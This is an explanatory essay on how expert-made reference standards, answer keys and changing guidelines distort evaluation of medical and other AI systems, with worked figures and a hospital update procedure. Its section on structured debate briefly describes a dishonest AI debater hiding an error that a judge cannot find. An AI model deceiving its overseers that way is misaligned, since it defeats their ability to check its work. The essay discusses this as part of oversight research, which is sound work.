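When a system finds something that experts miss, its correct finding counts as an error under a reference standard made by experts. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on 100 chest X-rays in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*. Fifty came from patients with laboratory-confirmed lung cancer, and 50 from people with normal CT scans.

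Ten chest radiologists read the X-rays without knowing the diagnoses. The researchers combined their readings into five standards. Four were the most experienced reader's opinion, a majority vote of seven, and agreed readings by groups of two and three. The fifth was latent class analysis, a statistical method that estimates each reader's tendencies from the pattern of all ten readers' answers. The researchers then used each standard to score a commercial AI system and ten other radiologists:

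| Standard | Cancers the standard included | Cancers the AI found | Normal X-rays the AI cleared | AI's lead in accuracy over radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and CT | 100% | 82.6% | 100% | 10.7 points |
| Most experienced reader | 70.2% | 87.0% | 86.6% | 2.6 points |
| Majority of seven | 68.8% | 94.6% | 85.5% | 2.1 points |
| Agreement of two | 62.2% | 97.5% | 83.5% | 3.2 points |
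| Agreement of three | 60.4% | 94.1% | 82.1% | 1.1 points |
| Latent class analysis | 72.6% | 97.4% | 90.0% | 5.4 points |

In the last five rows, "cancers" and "normal" mean what the readers decided, which changes the AI's scores. By majority vote, the readers recognised about 34 of the 50 cancers, and the AI found about 41. Suppose the AI found 32 of the readers' 34 and another 9 that they had missed. By the readers' standard, it found 32 of 34 cancers, or 94%. The other 9 count as false alarms, even though laboratory results show they were cancers, so the AI cleared 57 of 66 normal X-rays, or 86%.

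Latent class analysis reduced the AI's measured lead by about half, and the other four standards reduced it by at least 70%. They also made the radiologists look better, because the radiologists tended to miss the same faint cancers as the readers. The radiologists found 66.4% of the cancers by the laboratory standard but 83.8% by the majority vote. This kind of scoring puts a system that is no better than the experts at little disadvantage, but it can make a better system look equal to them or worse.

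Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the X-ray, so even a perfect reader would have missed them. Half the people in the study had cancer, far more than in ordinary practice, and the size of the distortion depends on that proportion. Two of the researchers had received grants from the AI system's maker, and one of them also held stock options in the company.

### When experts know what the data omit

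An algorithm can be more accurate than doctors overall and still lack something they know. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpertTest, a check for this. It was applied to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, whom doctors had either admitted to hospital or sent home.

The usual algorithm for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. Guidelines allow patients with a score of 0 or 1 to go home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor had to return to hospital within 30 days:

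| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients in need who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The last rule is the most accurate but probably the worst. About 42 of every 100 patients needed hospital care, and the rule would send 11 of those 42 home. Admitting patients with scores above 1 is a more reasonable rule to compare with the doctors' decisions. It misses slightly more patients than the doctors do but admits fewer people unnecessarily.

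#### How ExpertTest works

The score might seem to make the doctors' judgement unnecessary. ExpertTest checks whether their decisions contain anything that the nine facts do not:

1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to exchange the doctors' decisions, so that each patient gets the other's.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong, and repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times.
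4. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors were using something besides the nine facts.

Swapping the decisions for two patients changes the number of errors only if exactly one of them was admitted and exactly one needed care. Among 1,000 pairs, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the one who needed care. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, they would have been equally likely to admit either patient in each pair, and it would have been almost impossible for them to get 42 of the 44 right.

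The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score doesn't include this, and the hospital's records may not either.

The test supports the claim that no algorithm limited to those nine facts could replace everything the doctors contributed. This is weaker than the conclusion in Alur's (2023) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that accurate triage still requires a doctor's input, because an algorithm that also had the patients' medication lists might be able to replace the doctors' contribution. The doctors' extra knowledge showed up in only 44 of 1,000 pairs, so the test can't show how valuable that knowledge is.

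The doctors' decisions may also affect the outcomes used to judge them. A patient who is admitted can receive urgent treatment, which then counts as proof that he needed to be admitted. If the same patient had gone home and recovered, he would have counted as a correct discharge. This would make the doctors look well informed even if they had chosen at random. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is small because a different specialist decides on the treatment, and because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. Their method assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't change the outcome, which they list as an important limitation.

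#### Deciding when to ask the doctor

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into a way of combining expert and algorithmic judgement. Exact matches were scarce, because 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 mostly tiny groups with identical facts. The researchers therefore grouped patients whom no simple algorithm of a chosen type could usefully tell apart. This produced seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still contained information that those algorithms lacked.

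Within such a group, using the doctor's decision reduces the average squared error of the prediction by at least:

4 × (covariance of the doctor's decision and the outcome)²

Suppose half of a group's patients need hospital care. The doctor admits 60% of the group, and 40% of the group both need care and are admitted. If her decisions were unrelated to need, only 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, would be both. The difference, 0.1, is the covariance between her decisions and need. Without her decisions, the algorithms can do no better than predict 50% for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.25. Using her decisions reduces that error by at least 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. If the covariance is zero, her decisions don't improve the prediction, and the hospital can rely on the score for that group.

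#### The AI Clinician

Information missing from the data can also make a poor system look better than experts. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it recommended doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records from other hospitals, patients died least often when their doctors had given the doses the system would have chosen.

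That result doesn't show that following the system saves lives. A policy of never giving either treatment would also be linked to few deaths, because the doctors who "followed" it would be those whose patients were too well to need treatment. Omer Gottesman and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2018. Researchers can adjust for the measurements in the record, but not for what a doctor sees at the bedside and doesn't write down.

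Long courses of treatment also leave few patients to compare. If doctors matched the system's advice half the time, and each patient needed 18 decisions over three days, only about one patient in 262,000 would have received the system's treatment throughout. The outside database had about 79,000 admissions. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but the estimates then depend heavily on a few patients.

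Later researchers have added safety limits and asked narrower questions. In 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues worked with clinicians to define four kinds of dangerous treatment decision. The AI Clinician made three of the four kinds less often than doctors did, and training it with penalties for dangerous decisions made it safer. These results are useful, but they show only that the system avoids mistakes doctors already recognise.

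A 2025 study in *JAMA* looked at a single decision, when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. Its system recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment matched the recommendation had about 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for differences between patients. One decision is much easier to evaluate than 18, but the comparison still depends on the records containing the reasons for doctors' choices. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the system's advice would not have that weakness.

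### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Even tests whose questions have a single correct answer depend on experts, who write the answer keys and sometimes make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields, first released in January 2025. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI agent and human experts to check its text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of those answers.

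One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and theory suggests it would be a solid.

The exam's creators replied with their own review, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of questions in a similar set covering biology, chemistry and health. They promised to keep revising the exam. The two figures measure different things, since a reviewer may accept an answer that some published paper contradicts. Even going by the lower figure, a flawless system might score only 82%. A system that scored much higher would be suspect, because it would have to be reproducing the key's mistakes.

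Keeping questions that leading AI models got wrong probably made the errors more common, because a model nearly always "fails" a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. That leaves 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. FutureHouse also pointed out that reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

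Mathematics has the same problem, although its answers are less open to dispute. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some errors may have been in the wording, so the share of wrong answers could be lower. Even so, small differences between systems' scores on the old version were weak evidence of which system was better.

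A tester who writes an answer key can have a second expert solve each question without seeing the answer. She should also investigate any question where several strong systems give the same answer and the key gives a different one. This is an easy way to find the questions most worth checking, but it doesn't prove the key wrong, because the systems may share a mistake.

### Work that experts cannot judge unaided

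Investigating a disagreement works only if somebody can eventually understand both answers. As AI systems improve, they may produce work that experts can't evaluate in a reasonable time.

#### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can check a proof with a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean. The author writes every step in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Nobody could read that many carefully in a few days. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

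Lean can check a proof, but people still have to check the theorem's statement, which may differ slightly from what the author claims. For example, Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, and for natural numbers it defines 2 − 3 as 0. A careless translation of a theorem can therefore be true for a reason unrelated to the original. If the translation contains assumptions that contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

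Experts still have to read the theorem's statement, but that is far less work than reading the proof. They also have to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list, and trust the small part of Lean that checks the steps. Lean can't determine whether the theorem matters, and most professional decisions can't be proved correct this way.

#### Structured debate

In a structured debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could follow a dispute about work she couldn't evaluate alone.

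In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate between models that had read the story, but the debaters could quote from the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. A doctor who hears two systems argue about a new treatment may have no similar way to check their claims. Other experiments that year found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge already had the same information as the debaters.

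A dishonest debater might also give a long argument with an error that neither the judge nor the opponent can find. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this in theory, under certain assumptions about the problem. In practice, the judge has to trust that the true answer is easier to defend and that the two systems don't share a blind spot. A tester can check whether the true answer is easier to defend by using questions whose answers she knows and making the more persuasive system defend the wrong answer.

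#### Teaching the experts

Experts may be able to judge a system's work after learning the concepts it uses. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that influenced its choice of chess moves. They kept the patterns that were uncommon in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

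Four players are too few to measure the benefit, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. A comparison group that saw the same positions without AlphaZero's moves would show how much. The method also discards any patterns that the weaker program couldn't learn, and these may include the ideas hardest for people to judge.

The grandmasters scored points for finding AlphaZero's own move, so the study measured whether they had learned to agree with the program. This is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's results against strong opponents show that its moves are usually good. A medical system has no such record of wins. If it taught doctors a new sign of infection, they might start to find its recommendations convincing whether or not the sign was real. They should test the sign on patients already diagnosed by other tests before using it to judge the system.

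## Updating the standard when knowledge or values change

If doctors test a new sign of infection and find it reliable, the written standard and some of the reference answers are out of date. A standard also goes out of date when people change their minds about what matters. A hospital needs different evidence for each kind of change, and different people have the authority to approve each.

### Changes of fact and changes of value

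For example, a hospital might give its usual antibiotic when a patient has more than a 10% chance of having an infection the drug would cure, because it puts the harm of unneeded treatment at 1 and the benefit of needed treatment at 9. One patient's chance is 12%, so she should get the drug. The laboratory then reports that a third of the bacteria that cause this kind of infection have become resistant to the drug. Her chance falls to 12% × 2/3, or 8%, so she should no longer get it.

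Now suppose the hospital decides to count side effects three times as heavily. H rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. No patient's condition has changed, but the right answer switches from "treat" to "do not treat" for every patient with a p between 10% and 25%.

The two changes interact. The laboratory report alone reverses the decision for patients whose old p was between 10% and 15%, and the new threshold alone reverses it for those between 10% and 25%. Together they reverse it for every patient whose old p was between 10% and 37.5%, since two-thirds of 37.5% is 25%. A tester who worked out the effect of each change separately would miss the patients between 25% and 37.5%.

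| Change | Effect | Evidence needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| More bacteria are resistant | p falls | Laboratory results from local patients | Infection specialists |
| The drug damages kidneys more often than doctors thought | H rises | Studies of people who took it | Drug-safety specialists |
| People mind the side effects more than the hospital assumed | H rises | Patients' own answers about what they would accept | Patients, or the hospital where the harm falls on others |

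The last two changes both raise H, so a new threshold doesn't show which one happened. The hospital should record the reason, because a larger study could later overturn the kidney finding but not the patients' preferences.

Resistance can also change the formula in two ways. It lowers p if the drug is less likely to cure this patient, and it raises H if unneeded prescriptions create resistance that harms later patients. A committee that raises H because "the drug often fails now" counts those failures twice, since p already accounts for them.

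### How fast expert knowledge dates

In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 American guidelines and estimated that about a tenth were out of date after 3.6 years and half within 5.8 years, so they recommended reassessing guidelines every three years. Many guideline panels take longer. *Analysis of the Status of Chinese clinical practice guidelines development* found that panels had updated only a few of the Chinese guidelines written between 1997 and 2007, and that those updates took more than three years on average.

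An outdated guideline can still contain mostly good advice. In *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations*, researchers sampled 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines and searched for evidence published in the following four or five years. They found that 25 recommendations (22%) potentially needed an update, meaning that relevant new evidence existed, whether or not a panel had decided to change the advice. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, a plan for a similar study, also treats a recommendation as obsolete from the date of the first important study that might change it, though doctors may take years longer to hear about that study.

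Some recommendations last a much shorter time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many panels wrote living guidelines, revising individual recommendations as evidence arrived instead of waiting for a new edition. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 of these guidelines. The median lifespan was 739 days overall and 354 days for recommendations about treatments and other interventions. Thousands of researchers were studying a new disease at once, so these figures are probably close to the fastest that medical advice changes. A hospital that reviewed everything every three years would have used many of these treatment recommendations long after their panels had dropped them.

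New evidence can also show that an accepted practice never worked. In 2013, Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than an older or simpler alternative, while 138 (38%) supported the practice. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole. Still, once researchers have a reason to test a practice, its wide acceptance is only weak evidence that it works.

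### Whether language models keep up

A language model's training text spans decades, so it may contain the old advice far more often than the new. The obvious remedy is to give the model the current rule along with the question. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on 142 questions about current Australian rules, such as those on immunisation and subsidised medicines. Accuracy varied widely between models, but most errors disappeared when the researchers supplied the relevant rule.

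*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a harder task, built from 1,709 changes to recommendations in medical guidelines. For each change, the models were given the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and were asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the revision.

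Suppose an old guideline recommended ten days of antibiotics for all adults, and the new one recommends five days except in pregnancy. A model that answers "five days" has recognised the change but left out the exception. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
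| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Models seldom repeated the old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content, but 41.5% were incomplete. Outdated content was most common when the guideline revision changed the strength of a recommendation or the confidence in it (10.7%), and least common when the revision added something new (3.0%). Telling the model to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness to 82.6%, but barely made its answers more complete.

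Incomplete answers are not always dangerous. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. The study's main weakness is that GPT-5 also extracted and checked the guideline changes, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the test. The clinicians' results were similar to GPT-5's, but they reviewed only a small part of the data.

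The two studies are compatible. A model can usually answer a narrow question when it is given the rule, but it more often drops a condition when it has to write the whole recommendation, so a hospital can't assume that connecting a system to the latest guidelines will keep the system's advice current.

An old model can also look up to date if the test questions cover advice that hasn't changed. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, followed some recommendations in guidelines published later. The researchers read 20 such cases and found that the new guidelines sometimes repeated advice from earlier editions. To find out whether a model has kept up, testers should score it separately on recommendations that changed and those that stayed the same.

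### How an old test penalises an up-to-date system

Suppose a hospital has 500 test cases, each with two possible answers, and new guidance has reversed the correct answer in 100 of them. Nobody has updated the reference answers. The hospital tests two systems:

| | Correct on the 400 unchanged cases | New answer on the 100 changed cases | Score with old answers | Score with new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
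| Outdated system | 360 | 10 | 90% | 74% |
| Up-to-date system | 380 | 95 | 77% | 95% |

The up-to-date system is better on both groups of cases, but it scores 13 points lower on the old test. A hospital that relied on this test would buy the outdated system, and a developer who trained a good system on the old answers would teach it to give obsolete advice.

The old answers are still worth keeping, because a tester who reviews a decision from 2023 should use the 2023 answer, even though she needs the current one to decide whether a system is fit for use today. Every reference answer should therefore have a date, and testers should report every score with the version of the test that produced it. *AusClinBench* gives its questions a release number (currently 1.4.1) for this purpose.

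### A procedure for updates

A hospital could handle a change to its standard like this:

1. Decide in advance which events start a review. These might include a new guideline, a drug-safety warning, a rise in local resistance above a set level, a new version of the AI system, or doctors overruling it more often than usual.
2. Write down what changed, the evidence, whether it is a change of fact or of value, and who approved it. Give the standard a new version number and keep the old version.
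3. Find the affected cases and rubrics. This is much quicker if each one lists the recommendations it depends on.
4. Ask experts to answer the affected cases again without seeing the old answers. Include some cases that the change should not affect, in case it does.
5. Update the system and run it on the whole library of old cases.
6. Have experts review its answers to new cases, then release it on a few wards before the rest.

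The hospital should also schedule reviews, because some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. Looking for every relevant study takes a lot of work. The researchers who checked the four Spanish guidelines retrieved 39,136 references and found 69 important ones, or about one in 567.

Recording probabilities saves work in step 4. If the experts wrote "12% chance of infection, treat" instead of only "treat", the tester can work out the new answer whenever the threshold changes. She needs the experts again only when the evidence about that probability changes, or when the new threshold is so close to their estimate that a small error could change the answer.

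#### Rerunning old cases

MYCIN's developers recommended the library in step 5 because, as *The Problem of Evaluation* explains, new rules could interact unexpectedly with old ones and spoil advice the program used to get right. They suggested storing old cases on the computer and running them all through each revised version. Retraining a language model carries a similar risk, since a change meant to correct antibiotic doses can alter its answers on other subjects.

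The original advice was to check that performance on old cases did not get worse. After a change in the standard, the tester also has to check that the right answers did change:

| | System's answer changed | System's answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer changed | Probably a successful update, if it matches the new answer | The system is still following the old standard |
| Reference answer stayed the same | A side effect, which may be harmful | No sign of a problem, if the answer was right before |

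A total score doesn't show which answers an update made worse. If an update corrects 40 answers out of 500 but makes 25 correct ones wrong, the score still rises by 3 percentage points. An expert should read those 25 answers before the hospital accepts the update, because one of them might be a missed case of meningitis.

As with training, some cases should stay hidden from the developer, and the hospital should add new ones regularly.

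#### Going back to the old version

The hospital needs the previous version of the system in case the new one causes harm, but going back can bring back old mistakes. Suppose an update adds the new resistance data but accidentally stops the system from checking for penicillin allergies. Restoring the old version brings back the allergy check, but also the recommendation to use a drug that now often fails. Until the developer fixes the update, the hospital would have to warn doctors about that drug or switch off the system's antibiotic advice. Before the release, the hospital should decide who can order these steps, so that no one has to wait for a committee.

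### Rules for changing approved systems

Regulators have to prevent untested changes without delaying useful ones so long that approved systems become outdated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced this problem with laboratory machines that test whether an antibiotic works against a patient's bacteria. The machines rely on breakpoints, the cut-offs that separate bacteria the antibiotic should treat from resistant ones.

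The FDA's *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Test (AST) System Devices* (2023) explains that breakpoints change as doctors learn which treatments succeed and as new forms of resistance appear. Manufacturers would normally need to submit a new application before updating the breakpoints on a device's label, and labels have often been out of date. Since 2017, the agency has cleared many new machines with a plan for adopting new breakpoints, so their makers can update the breakpoints without applying again. Many older machines had no such plan, and the guidance describes how manufacturers can extend an approved plan to some of them.

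#### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA now allows similar plans for medical AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the agency authorises it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

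- A description of each planned change, specific enough to test.
- A protocol that covers the data, retraining, evaluation and release. It should say how the manufacturer will determine the reference standard, keep test data separate, set pass marks in advance and inform users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

One of the agency's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The plan for this system allows changes that speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the system and makes it 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application. It would need to submit one to sell a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't cover that.

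The FDA's current guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), issued in August 2025, is a set of recommendations, and the plans are optional. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers found all four elements they looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify users, in 72% of those 43 plans. Some devices may never need a plan, so the low figure doesn't prove that the other 751 are out of date.

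These plans suit changes of fact better than changes of value. The FDA wants changes to maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness, and better resistance data can do that by any measure. But raising the treatment threshold from 10% to 25% means fewer side effects and more untreated infections, so whether it is an improvement depends on the values in dispute. A manufacturer could offer a range of thresholds in its original application and test each one, leaving the choice to the hospital.

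The plans also depend on the manufacturer knowing in advance what will change. This is harder with generative AI, the type that produces text or images, because a manufacturer may build its device on another company's model. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper about such devices in August. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device could change through its underlying model, its prompts or the way it retrieves information. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It is taking comments until 19 October 2026, so this is not yet policy.

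Other countries are adopting the same idea. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), an international forum of device regulators has published final guidance on such plans for all medical software. The guidance assumes that the software's intended use will stay the same.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, to be assessed again after a "substantial modification". A change to a system already on the market is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after their release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial.

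Like the American rule, the European one therefore rewards manufacturers who plan ahead. It also covers users, so a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. The EU is still phasing in the rules for high-risk systems, so there is little evidence yet of how regulators will apply this definition to a new prompt or a different threshold.

### Revising written principles

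Expert values can change as much as expert knowledge. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Better treatments explain part of the reversal, but doctors had also come to believe that patients have a right to know. An AI system that followed the 1961 doctors' preference would have made the wrong choice in nearly every case by the later doctors' standard.

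Companies that write general principles for language models expect to revise them. Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, was mostly a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version gives much longer explanations, and Anthropic expects parts of it to look wrong in hindsight. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. It has revised it several times since and keeps dated versions online, so outsiders can see what changed.

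Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public for input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them. Only about half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to compare possible replies to sensitive questions. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed some passages where they did not.

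These exercises help find principles that many people reject. They are a weaker source of authority because the companies chose the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt, and 1,000 people can't represent everyone who uses the models. People may also prefer a reply for its tone without endorsing the principle behind it.

A hospital can make a change in its values less vague by showing people which decisions would change. Before voting to "count side effects three times as heavily," which sounds reasonable to many people, the committee should see some of the patients with a 10% to 25% chance of infection who would no longer get antibiotics, including a few who turned out to be infected. If its members would still treat most of these patients, they don't want to raise the treatment threshold to 25%.

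Changing the document doesn't change the system, which may need retraining and has to go through the same tests as any other update.

### Frozen values and feedback

If nobody revises a system's values, it will keep applying them after most people have rejected them. A doctor with old-fashioned views eventually retires, but an AI system can apply the same views to millions of patients for as long as someone runs it. Younger doctors who train with it may also learn those views.

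Frequent revision creates a different risk, because the system may partly shape the opinions used to revise it. Suppose doctors worry more about resistance than they used to and would now set the threshold at 25%, but they work every day with a system that uses 10%. When the hospital surveys them, they answer 17.5%, halfway between the two, and the hospital updates the system to match.

The next survey result depends on how the system influenced the doctors. If they still privately favour 25% and moved towards the system only in their survey answers, the next survey gives 21.25% and the one after that about 23%. The feedback delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If working with the system has changed their actual opinion to 17.5%, the threshold stays at 17.5%, and their perfect agreement with it in the next survey would look like proof that the hospital had chosen correctly.

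Some evidence suggests that this kind of influence is real. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of ideas in people's conversations with ChatGPT models fell after some new versions came out. A feedback loop could explain the drop, but so could a change in who used the models or why. Neither study followed professionals for years, so how far doctors' values would move is unknown.

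Experts' skills may change as well. Another 2025 study looked at colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed. But if regular use of AI makes doctors worse at the task, a tester who recruits those doctors will get a lower human baseline, which will make the system look better by comparison.

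Frozen values are easier to detect than feedback. If a hospital leaves its threshold at 10% for five years, doctors who disagree will overrule the system and complain, and a survey will show the gap between their views and the threshold. Feedback closes that gap by changing the doctors' views. A hospital should therefore update facts as soon as the evidence is good enough, but change values only at scheduled reviews. It should publish its reasons for each change and wait long enough to be sure the change isn't a response to a passing fashion or a budget crisis.

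The reviews should include people whom the system has had little chance to influence. The hospital can record doctors' and patients' views before it installs the system, then later survey similar people at hospitals that don't use it. If opinions have changed in the same way in both places, the system probably isn't the cause. This comparison will become harder as similar systems spread, so the hospital should collect those first views before that happens.
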